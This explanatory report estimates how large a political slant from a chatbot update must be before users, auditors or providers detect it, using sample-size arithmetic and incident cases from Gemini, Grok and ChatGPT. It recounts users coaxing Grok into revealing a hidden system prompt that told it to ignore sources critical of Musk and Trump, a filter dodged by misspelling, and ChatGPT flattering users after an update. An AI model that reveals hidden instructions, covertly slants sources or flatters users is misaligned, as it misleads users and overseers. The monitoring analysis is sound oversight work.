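# How large a political slant from one AI model update must be before anyone notices

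## What counts as a slant, an update and noticing

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write answers piece by piece. The company that runs a chatbot, its provider, can replace or adjust the model at any time. The chatbot's name stays the same, and hundreds of millions of people may be using the new version within a day.

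Many chatbot users ask political questions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election, and that 39% of US voters in a February 2026 poll said they were very or somewhat likely to use one to learn about candidates or elections.

An observer's detection threshold is the smallest shift to the left or right that the observer would usually notice between the old and new versions of a model, with given data and a given method. The threshold depends on who is looking, what form the lean takes, and what the observer wants to know.

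### Slant

A slant is a systematic tendency of a chatbot's answers to favour one political side. A single lopsided answer is weak evidence of a slant, because the next one may lean the other way. A slant can show in an answer's position, framing or choice of sources. The invented answers below all concern a proposed law that would limit rent rises to 3% a year, and the two answers in each row differ in only one respect.

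| Form of slant | Answer that favours tenants | Answer that favours landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Position taken | "The evidence is mixed. On balance, I would vote for the cap." | "The evidence is mixed. On balance, I would vote against the cap." |
| Framing | "The law would protect tenants from rent rises above 3% a year." | "The law would forbid landlords to raise rents by more than 3% a year." |
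| Source preference | "Forecasts for new building differ. Start with the tenants' federation's report." | "Forecasts for new building differ. Start with the landlords' association's report." |

Anyone can spot a stated position in one reading. The slant in the framing pair is harder to spot because both sentences describe the same rule accurately, but one words it as a protection and the other as a prohibition. In the source pair, neither answer argues for or against the cap, and the slant takes effect only if the reader opens the report. A person who sees only one answer from either pair has little evidence of a slant.

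AI providers' definitions of political bias may differ from the one used here. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing political questions without good reason. Presenting opinions corresponds to position and uneven coverage to framing, which OpenAI accepts can be biased even when every fact is correct. OpenAI excluded answers that depend on web search because separate systems find and select the sources, so its score leaves out most of what source preference would mean in practice. Its definition also includes amplification, which need not produce an overall slant. A chatbot that amplified left-wing anger for left-wing users and right-wing anger for right-wing users would score poorly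 with OpenAI, yet it would favour neither side overall.

Refusals are also hard to classify as slanted or neutral. Each one looks even-handed by itself, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that refuses only one side's questions could be biased overall.

The same paper explains why distance from neutrality is a poor measure of slant. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are themselves a political position and declining to take any position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. OpenAI's scale has a zero, but even the reference answers its staff wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero on it.

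A shift is easier to agree on than a slant. Two people who disagree about whether the August answers on rent caps were fair can still agree that the September answers moved towards tenants. To do so, they need a baseline, a record of how the system answered before the update. The baseline may itself be slanted, and an update meant to remove a slant is also a shift. OpenAI, for example, reports that its GPT-5 models score about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. An observer who always compares this week with last week can miss a long series of small steps in one direction that a comparison with last year's answers might reveal.

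### Updates, and answers that vary without one

A model update is any change by the provider that alters the answers served under the same product name. The obvious case is a new set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. But the provider can also leave most of the system alone and

- fine-tune the existing weights, which means training them a little further on selected examples;
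- rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message;
- change the routing, so that a different model handles certain questions;
- adjust the guardrails, the filters that check questions on the way in and answers on the way out;
- alter how the chatbot searches the web or what it remembers about each user.

Metaxa and Engler write that many companies note changes to their models, but that unannounced fine-tuning is always possible and companies disclose new system prompts inconsistently. An outsider therefore cannot assume that a list of release dates includes every update.

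A different answer doesn't imply an update either. Chatbots normally choose each token, or piece of text, partly at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability, so two people can get different answers to the same question from the same model.

A model can give different answers to the same request even with the randomness switched off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, set to always choose the most probable token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differ because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That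 order depends on how many requests the server handles together, and so on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and the texts may diverge from there. When the researchers fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 answers matched.

A program that only compares texts would register the "Queens" difference, even though nobody would call it political. An unchanged system can also give different answers when asked the same question twice. A real shift has to be distinguishable from this run-to-run variation. Metaxa and Engler report from preliminary research that an observer should repeat a question fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result.

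Answers can also change for reasons outside the model. A chatbot that searches the web will answer differently once the web has changed, and one with a memory feature will answer differently for a user whose job and opinions it has stored. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) swapped the contested term in a question without changing its substance. Open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) then supported the opposite side of the issue in 16.9% of matched pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2%. A person who asks about "undocumented immigrants" in spring and "illegal immigrants" in autumn could therefore see the model switch sides without any update. Answers also moved towards whatever ideology the user had stated.

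### What an observer may be asking

Suppose a chatbot backed the rent cap in 50% of its answers in August and in 54% in September. Someone comparing the two sets of answers may want to know whether anything changed, whether the change has a political direction, or what caused it.

Change detection means finding out whether anything changed. Any difference beyond run-to-run variation counts, including longer answers, a new layout or different adjectives. An update that only makes answers shorter changes nearly all of them without favouring any political side.

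To measure the direction of a slant, a person or a program has to score each answer as favouring tenants, landlords or neither, and researchers dispute how to do that well. A bias score may not show direction. For example, OpenAI's runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased, so equally mild leans to the left and right could get the same score.

The cause is even harder to establish. The four extra points might come from new weights, from one edited sentence in the system prompt, or, if the tenants' federation published a report in September, from the chatbot's web search now finding it. These can look the same from outside.

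### Who is looking

An ordinary user sees only a few conversations, most of them not about politics, and rarely asks the same question twice. Old chats may remain in the user's account, but they are a poor baseline because the wording, topic and stored memory will have changed.

An outside auditor, such as a university group or a newspaper, can choose thousands of questions and ask each one repeatedly in the same wording. Auditors often work through the API, the interface through which software queries a model. It is cheap and quick, but it often leaves out the system prompt, memory and search that shape answers in the consumer product, so an audit through the API can miss an update made there. Metaxa and Engler stress that nobody outside the company can find out afterwards what a chatbot would have answered last month to a question that no one asked it, so an auditor who starts after a suspicious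 update has no baseline. They therefore argue for longitudinal monitoring, which means asking the same questions at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a change.

The provider sees the most, because it knows when it made each change and what the change was. If it keeps the old version, it can put the same questions to both versions before release. It can also examine the answers that real users receive. OpenAI did so with a sample of its traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That percentage is of every response, including recipes and computer code. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. At one response per message, 0.01% of that would be 1.8 million responses a week.

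Real traffic is also harder to compare over time than answers to an auditor's fixed list of questions, because users change. Zu compared US conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Afterwards, Americans who talked politics with chatbots expressed more opinions, used more emotional language and took more extreme positions, while users elsewhere showed no comparable change. Since models tend to follow the stance of the person asking, the political lean of a provider's live answers could move in such a week without an update. This is an inference from the two studies together, and neither tested it directly.

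### How observers count size and error

The simplest way to measure a shift is in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 54% in the share of answers favouring the cap is four percentage points, but it is also an 8% increase on the original share. Reports that mix the two measures can mislead.

Some audits score each answer instead of counting yes and no. Because their scales differ, researchers often convert shifts into standard deviations (SD), the usual distance of scores from their average. If one audit scores answers from −10 to +10 with an SD of 2, and another from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20, then a shift of half a point in the first and a shift of 5 points in the second are both 0.25 SD. But when scores cluster tightly, the SD is small, so a shift that few readers would care about can look large in these units.

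A test for a shift can make two kinds of error. The first is a false alarm, in which the test reports a shift although the chatbot hasn't changed. This can happen because answers vary by chance. An unchanged chatbot that backs the cap half the time might back it 45 times in one batch of 100 answers and 55 times in the next. The false alarm rate is the probability of a false alarm each time an unchanged chatbot is tested, and researchers commonly accept 5%. At that rate, an auditor who tests an unchanged chatbot once a week would expect two or three false alarms a year.

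The opposite error is to miss a real shift. Power is the probability that a test detects a shift of a given size when it has occurred. A test with 80% power for a four-point shift detects, on average, four out of five such shifts. With a fixed number of answers, a stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more real shifts. Collecting more answers reduces both errors, though the number needed rises steeply as the shift gets smaller.

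### Illustration: one percentage point at the scale of ChatGPT

Those extra answers are worth paying for because even a small shift in slant can reach many users. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian business news report. If 1% of them ask one political question a week, a one-point shift in slant changes about 120,000 of the 12 million political answers they get each week.

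The 1% is an assumption and is probably low. Zu found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. However, the definition was broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency, the collections are not a representative sample of users, and the 3.9% is a share of conversations, not of people. The British figure of 13% of eligible voters in a single week also suggests that 1% is low, but that was the week before an election.

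The 120,000 figure counts altered answers, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many minds they change. Zu found that most political use is practical, and that people want information, a draft or help with a document far more often than they want to argue. Someone who asks for a summary of a court ruling is not asking for a position, so a slant is more likely to appear in the framing and sources. On these assumptions, each of the 120,000 people would have received one altered answer that week, with no unaltered one to compare it with.

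## Failures that were caught within days

Users have spotted several political failures within days of the first odd answers circulating, even without unaltered answers for comparison. Of the five well-documented cases, one involved pictures that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024, and four involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in 2025. In four of the five cases, a single answer was enough to alert users. In the fifth, users found the problem by reading the chatbot's instructions.

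### Answers that needed no comparison

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Creative Bloq's *Google Gemini's diversity debacle is the weirdest AI incident yet* (2024) reproduces some of the X posts that set off the complaints. On 20 February a user wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". The next day another user, who had assumed that people were exaggerating, asked for America's Founding Fathers and got the same kind of result on the first try. Others posted images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) reports that one of them had deliberately misspelled "soldier" to get past Google's filters.

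Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that staff had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had also grown too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. The pause came two days after the first widely shared post about the problem, but the feature had already been public for nearly three weeks.

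Grok's failures surfaced faster, partly because it replies publicly on X, where any user can tag it under a post. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the reply bot's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic, a change xAI later called unauthorised. For several hours, users who asked about other things received remarks about "white genocide", the claim that white South African farmers are victims of a racial extermination campaign. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a reply that gave another player's statistics and then turned to attacks on farmers.

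Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested the chatbot herself by posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?" It replied with an answer about white genocide. She also noticed that its answers kept making nearly identical points, though chatbot answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had written the response in and that it was coming up far more often than intended.

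The replies were mildly worded. Grok called the claim "highly controversial" or "highly debated" and then set out what some people argue. In answer to a question about South African farms, such a reply would have seemed ordinary, and the change would have been a slant in framing on one subject. Platformer made a similar point at the time, writing that the irrelevance of the replies all but guaranteed that the attempt would backfire and that later interventions would probably be subtler and more relevant.

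In July the content of Grok's replies revealed the problem. On Friday 4 July Musk told X users that his company had improved Grok and they should notice a difference. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update that weekend instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July Grok's public replies included antisemitic stereotypes, praise of Hitler and the name "MechaHitler".

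xAI gave its own account late the following Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Staff saw bad responses the next morning, and the update stayed live for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. The company's first public statement came that evening and credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

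Finding the cause took longer than noticing the problem, which anyone on X could see. NPR linked the posts to the instruction about political incorrectness, which xAI had removed on the Tuesday. xAI blamed three other lines, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Its staff found those lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes.

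The November episode favoured a person more than a party, although Musk is a political figure. Complex's *Grok Glazingly Argues Elon Musk Is More Fit Than LeBron James* reported that, days after xAI introduced Grok 4.1, users began sharing answers that ranked Musk above almost anyone. Moore, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI claims he is fitter than Mike Tyson*, wrote that users had begun to notice over the week and that Grok continued giving such answers for much of Thursday 20 November. When a journalist asked Grok for the greatest person in history, it named Musk, according to MobileSyrup (2025). eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* describes an exchange in which Grok preferred Musk to the quarterback Peyton Manning for the 1998 American football draft.

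Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to trick the model. The Daily Beast (2025) objected that many of the questions were open-ended. The only evidence linking the failure to Grok 4.1 is its timing.

### An instruction that users read

The February 2025 case matters most for detecting small shifts, because it was found by reading the model's instructions rather than its answers. xAI had released Grok 3 that week, and some of its answers named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. According to eWeek, a user asked Grok "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" and had it print all the instructions it was following. The instructions included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traces the circulated screenshots to an X user who posts as Wyatt Walls.

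The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) covered the reports on 23 February and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin's confirmation later that day. He said that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that xAI had reversed it after users complained. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

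The instruction slanted Grok's choice of sources by removing certain evidence from the material it could draw on, but it did not tell Grok to defend Musk or Trump. A reader would have seen a normal reply with normal sources. To detect the slant, an outside auditor would have had to ask the right question many times before and after the change and compare which sources appeared. Chance variation would have made the comparison less clear. The Decoder had noted a day earlier that Grok's answers depended on the wording and partly on luck, and that examples defending Musk and Trump were also available. Walls got Grok to criticise both men while the instruction was in force.

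One sentence of the prompt showed that something had changed, which way the change leaned and what had caused it. The size of the change is unknown because nobody measured how many answers the instruction altered.

Reading the prompt was harder than Babuschkin suggested. He said he was glad that xAI was "keeping the prompts open", but The Decoder pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Users had to coax it out of the chatbot, and a chatbot can invent such text. In February, xAI's confirmation removed the doubt. During the May episode, Platformer warned against trusting a prompt that Grok had supposedly revealed.

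xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, only after the May incident. On the morning of 8 July, as the antisemitic posts were spreading, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about another new instruction, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That is again a source preference, and again users objected to the instruction itself.

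This method works only when the slant is written in a text that outsiders can get. Training can produce the same preference for sources without any written instruction. A published prompt may also be incomplete. The old instructions that xAI blamed in July came in through a change to other code, so someone reading only the prompt might have missed them.

| Case | When the change went live | First public notice | Who noticed, and by what sign | Response | Main sources for dates |
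|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's historical images | Start of February 2024 (launch of the feature) | 20 February 2024 | X users, from absurd pictures | Pause on 22 February, explanation on 23 February | Raghavan; Morris; Creative Bloq |
| Grok told to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | By 23 February 2025, exact day unknown | By 23 February 2025 | X users, from the system prompt | Reversal confirmed on 23 February | The Decoder |
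| Grok's "white genocide" answers | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific | 14 May 2025 | X users, from off-topic public replies | Replies stopped within hours, explanation late on 15 May | Newsday; Platformer |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific | 8 July 2025 | X users and xAI staff, from extreme public replies | Shutdown after 16 hours, first statement on 8 July, apology on 11 July | Engadget; Bloomberg Government |
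| Grok's praise of Musk | Unknown; Grok 4.1 came out days earlier | Week of 17 November 2025 | X users, from absurd comparisons | Musk blamed "adversarial prompting"; some replies disappeared | Moore; MobileSyrup |

### Shifts that never make the list

These cases can't show that users catch political failures quickly. They are subject to a selection effect, because a failure has to be noticed before it can appear in the table.

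Suppose providers release 1,000 updates in a year and five cause scandals like Grok's. The news would report five incidents whether 200 of the other updates also moved answers on rent caps by four points or none of them moved anything. Estimating how often small shifts go unnoticed would require a sample of updates chosen without regard to whether anyone complained.

At least one shift was quieter, and it concerned the same question that led to the February discovery. On 13 April 2025 The Decoder reported that Grok no longer named Trump and Musk when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and instead answered that the largest source was hard to determine. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both did this, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of deliberate change, although it had no prompt or company statement to confirm it. The new answer was on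 topic and moderate in tone, so a first-time reader would have found nothing odd. The reporter could spot the difference because the site had a record of the February answers. Since The Decoder gave no date for the change, the new answer may have been in place for up to seven weeks.

Other shifts in Grok also came to light only because someone repeated old questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* did this with political quizzes. Providers also routinely edit their prompts on political matters. Platformer cites a review of the 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which found many small fixes added after release. One told Claude to recognise Trump as president, because its training data ended before he took office. That edit is harmless, but it shows that instructions on political subjects can change with no visible sign in most conversations.

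Four of the five cases involve Grok, but this doesn't show that Grok shifts more often than its rivals. Its shifts are easier to notice because its replies are public, users had seen its prompts, and its politically prominent owner announces changes in advance. A ChatGPT answer normally goes to one person. ChatGPT's behavior also shifts, as it did when a silent OpenAI update in April 2025 made it flatter its users.

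The incidents are also a poor guide to the smallest noticeable shift, because a percentage does not measure how conspicuous they were. If one public reply in 1,000 praises Hitler, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point, 10,000 replies will contain about ten such posts, and one screenshot is enough to draw attention. A rise in support for a rent cap from 50% to 54% is a shift forty times larger, yet no single answer looks out of place. Google's explanation does not give the share of images that went wrong, and xAI's July account, as Engadget quotes it, gives no figure for replies either.

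Two prominent findings in 2026 came from deliberate investigations. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) describes a newspaper test in which every chatbot, including Grok, leaned left. If a lean is steady, users have no change to notice. *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026), published by the conservative site Legal Insurrection, reports on an NPR investigation from shortly before the US midterm elections. NPR found ChatGPT citing sham local news sites that promoted Democrats, and nobody knows who runs them. This is another problem with sources, but it may not involve a model update, because someone can build websites and wait for a chatbot's search to find them.

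### One refusal and one endorsement

Users also report slant that may not exist. On 12 September 2026 the publicist Erica Knight, who has advised the FBI director Kash Patel, posted two ChatGPT replies on X. The Western Journal's *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance* (2026) gives her account. She had asked ChatGPT to improve a post she had written promoting JD Vance, the Republican vice president. ChatGPT offered a neutral version and said it couldn't "strengthen a political endorsement or assess his suitability for president". When she submitted a post promoting Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, ChatGPT rewrote it and called him a formidable candidate for 2028. Knight concluded that the model "favors Newsom and censors JD".

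She may be right, but an even-handed chatbot could produce the same result. Suppose ChatGPT refuses 30% of such requests, whichever politician they concern. The chance that it refuses the Vance post and accepts the Newsom post is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. If 100 people tried the experiment, about 21 could post Knight's result and about 21 could post the opposite. The other 58 or so would have nothing to post because both their requests received the same treatment.

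The 30% figure is invented, but large variation does occur. Brookings asked seven chatbots each quiz question three times. The least consistent, a conservative chatbot called Arya, gave different answers to 42.5% of 80 questions. ChatGPT may well be more consistent.

A complaint nearly identical to Knight's had already run into this problem in January 2026. A widely shared screenshot showed ChatGPT declining to make the case for voting for Trump but agreeing to make it for Kamala Harris. According to Livemint's *Did ChatGPT convince users to vote for Kamala Harris?*, which had not verified the claims, another user tried a similar request and got an answer for Trump. A third asked whether the original tests had used the same model version and wording and been run at the same time.

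The Western Journal's article does not show that Knight's two posts were identical except for the name. If the Vance post made a stronger claim about the presidency, ChatGPT might have refused because of that claim rather than because of Vance's name.

The Gemini complaints also began with individual posts, but strangers who tried the same thing got the same result at once. Golbeck did too, with her dog show photo. The replies to Knight that the Western Journal quotes raise other complaints, such as refused requests for a Bible verse and for New York's voter registration figures, and don't repeat her test.

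A changed answer is no easier to interpret than a pair. Four days after Knight's post, *ChatGPT Erases History, Hides Its Previous Response Comparing Trump to Hitler* (Moon, 2026) treated a later, different ChatGPT answer as an attempt to hide the earlier one. OpenAI could have changed something in between, but the difference could also be run-to-run variation.

To test Knight's claim, someone would have to send the same post many times with only the name changed. If ChatGPT refused 17 of 20 requests for Vance and 3 of 20 for Newsom, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 7 refusals to 5 easily could be. The test would also need other pairs of politicians, since a difference between Vance and Newsom might not reflect a difference between their parties. Knight also wrote that the censorship "is beginning", and testing that claim of change would require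 a baseline.

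## How many answers it takes to see a small shift

Twenty requests for each politician would settle Knight's complaint only if ChatGPT treated Vance and Newsom very differently. With that many requests, an auditor can reliably detect only a difference of about 44 percentage points or more. A slant that can't be seen in any single answer is probably much smaller than that. The number of answers needed to detect it depends on how much answers vary by chance, and an auditor can calculate that number before collecting any answers.

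### From chance variation to a sample size

Suppose again that a chatbot backed the rent cap in 50% of its answers in August and 54% in September, after an update. An auditor collects a batch of answers each month and scores each one "yes" if it backs the cap and "no" if it doesn't.

The two batches will differ even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The share of yes answers in a batch typically differs from the chatbot's true share by about one standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n answers and a true share p. With 100 answers and a true share of 50%, that is 5 points. The difference between two such batches has a larger standard error, 7.1 points, because both batches vary.

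The auditor then has to decide how large a difference should raise the alarm. For an unchanged chatbot, the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other 5% of the time, so an auditor who accepts a 5% false alarm rate draws the line there. With 100 answers a month, the line is at 13.9 points. A true shift that lies exactly on the line would set off the alarm only half the time, because chance pulls the measured difference below the line as often as above it. To set it off 80% of the time, the true shift must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 2.80 standard errors in all. Solving for n gives

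$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

- n is the number of answers the auditor needs from each version, and the 2 is there because both batches vary.
- d is the true shift, written as a fraction, so four points is 0.04.
- p is the share of yes answers. If the two versions differ, their average will do.
- α is the false alarm rate. The auditor halves it because the shift may go left or right, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a rate of 5%.
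- β is the chance of missing the shift. At 80% power it is 20%, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general version for comparing two language models. He calls d the minimum detectable effect, meaning the smallest true shift that a test finds with a stated probability, here 80%.

When the share is near 50%, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 390 answers from each version, a 4-point shift about 2,450 and a 1-point shift about 39,000. A shift half as large takes four times as many answers to detect because the formula squares d.

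Too few answers can also mislead. With 100 answers a month, the auditor would detect the four-point shift only about 9% of the time, hardly more often than an unchanged chatbot would set off a false alarm. Any alarm would exaggerate the shift, because the measured difference must reach 14 points to trigger it, and about one alarm in fifteen would point in the wrong direction, towards landlords. A newspaper that tested many chatbots this way and printed only the results that raised an alarm would report shifts more than three times their true size.

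Shares far from 50% vary less, so shifts in them are easier to find. Detecting a rise from 5% to 9% takes about 640 answers from each model version, roughly a quarter of the number needed for a rise from 50% to 54%. In July 2025, one post praising Hitler was enough to notice a change because chatbots normally write almost no such posts.

### Three observers

Solving the formula for d gives each observer's threshold, which is about 2 divided by the square root of n for shares near 50%.

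| Observer | Answers before and after the update | Smallest shift usually found | Altered answers in the second batch at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a long chat history | 50 each | 28 points | 14 |
| An outside auditor | 5,000 each | 2.8 points | 140 |
| The provider | 1,000,000 each | 0.2 points | about 2,000 |

The first row assumes more data than most users would have. Few people have 50 comparable political conversations with a chatbot before an update and 50 after it, and fewer still would score them.

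If 1% of ChatGPT's users each asked one political question a week, it would give 12 million political answers a week, and a million answers is less than a tenth of that. Even at the provider's threshold of 0.2 points, an update could change about 24,000 of those answers each week and still go unnoticed one time in five.

All three thresholds are best cases, because the formula treats each answer as a separate piece of evidence.

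### Two hundred questions asked 25 times

An auditor who collects 5,000 answers usually gets them by repeating a shorter list of questions, for example by asking 200 questions 25 times each. The 25 answers to one question are similar. If a chatbot almost always supports free school meals, its twenty-fifth answer on the subject adds little information to the first.

Miller splits the variation in scores into two parts, the variation between questions and the variation between repeated answers to the same question. For yes/no scores near 50%, the two add up to 0.25. Suppose that a fifth of that, 0.05, lies between questions, which is the same as saying that answers to one question have a correlation of 0.2. The other 0.20 lies between repeated answers. Asking each question 25 times divides the second part by 25 and leaves the first part alone. The variance of the average score over 200 questions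 is therefore

(0.05 + 0.20/25) / 200 = 0.00029.

The 5,000 answers give the same variance as about 860 independent ones, so the auditor's threshold for detecting a shift rises from 2.8 points to 6.7.

Asking each of the 200 questions more times would barely help, since even unlimited repetition would only lower the threshold to 6.3 points. Asking 1,000 questions five times each, for the same 5,000 answers, would lower it to 3.8. Metaxa and Engler's advice to repeat a question fifteen to twenty-five times makes sense for learning how the chatbot answers that question, but an auditor interested in its politics in general does better to spend the money on more questions.

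The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and it would be higher for a chatbot that answers more consistently. At 0.5, the 5,000 answers carry as much information as about 385 independent answers, and the threshold for detecting a shift is 10 points.

Questions can also overlap. Ten questions about rent measure much the same thing, so a questionnaire built from a few topics holds less evidence than its length suggests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large as the simple calculation gave. With that much overlap, the smallest shift a political questionnaire could detect would be about three times as large.

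An auditor can recover much of the loss by asking the same questions before and after the update. If the chatbot backs free school meals 90% of the time in August and 93% in September, the auditor can subtract one from the other, and it no longer matters that this question scores far above the average. The variation between questions then enters only to the extent that the update moved some questions more than others. In Miller's formula, the variance of the measured shift becomes

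(ω² + 0.20/25 + 0.20/25) / 200,

where ω² is the variance of the true shift from question to question. If the update moves every question by the same amount, ω² is zero and the threshold drops to 2.5 points, slightly better than 5,000 unrelated answers would give. If the shifts vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 3.2 points. At 22 points it is 5.0, and most of the benefit has gone.

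An update that changed only the chatbot's answers on rent would produce that kind of unevenness. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample of all the questions somebody might have asked, so ω² counts as noise. An auditor who makes the narrower claim that the answers to these 200 questions have moved can leave ω² out and keep the threshold of 2.5 points.

Even so, 200 questions is a short list. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions in an example where two models' scores correlate at 0.5 across questions and repeated answers don't vary. He made a subtraction error, and his formula gives about 727, which is still more than three times 200.

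Some APIs supply the probabilities of candidate tokens, so the auditor can read off the chance of a single-word answer such as "yes" without repeating the question. Miller warns against another shortcut, turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At the lowest setting, a question that would otherwise get a "yes" 51% of the time gets one practically every time. A move from 49% to 51% would then look like a complete reversal, while a move from 60% to 64% would not show up.

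### Every topic, every week

An auditor who monitors a chatbot usually wants to know on which topics its answers have shifted, and doesn't know when the next update will come. If they test 20 topics separately every week, they run 1,040 tests a year. At a 5% false alarm rate, an unchanged chatbot would set off about 52 false alarms a year, or one a week.

Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* describes the same problem in a police search. Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file, such as a photograph. If the police run an imperfect detector on every picture on a suspect's computer, it will flag many of them even if the suspect has hidden nothing.

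The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 topics, the rate for each test falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the alarm threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02. Finding a 10-point shift on one topic then takes about 750 answers per side instead of 390. The chance of any false alarm in a given week is then at most 5%, which could still mean two or three a year. Correcting for all 1,040 tests in the year takes about three times the original sample.

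The auditor can also pool the 20 topics into one score. With 390 answers per topic, a pooled test usually finds an average shift of 2.2 points, while separate tests with the Bonferroni correction need a shift of about 14 points on a topic. Pooling is therefore much better at finding an update that moves every topic three points to the left. But if an update moves one topic by 20 points and leaves the other 19 alone, the average moves by only one point, and the pooled test will probably miss it. Ker similarly found that the best way to hide a message in a set of pictures depends on the detector. Putting it in as few pictures as possible works best against a detector that counts suspicious pictures, but spreading it out makes no difference if the detector averages the scores of all the pictures.

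Auditors monitoring a model may also be tempted to check the results as they come in and stop when they seem convincing. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests let auditors check any number of times without raising the rate. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses such a test, in which the evidence takes the form of a gambler's winnings.

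A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new answer, at odds that would be fair if the chatbot had not changed. If it has not changed, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that their money ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they look and whenever they stop.

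Suppose the auditor knows that the old version backed the rent cap exactly half the time, and the gambler suspects a rise to 54%. The gambler multiplies the money by 1.08 after each yes and by 0.92 after each no. If the true share is still 50%, the money stays the same on average. If it is 54%, the money reaches 20 after about 940 answers, and if it is 60%, after about 230. A large shift therefore ends the test early, whereas a test with a fixed sample would collect all its answers first. This gambler would lose money on a shift towards landlords, so a careful auditor would split the stake between two gamblers, one for each direction.

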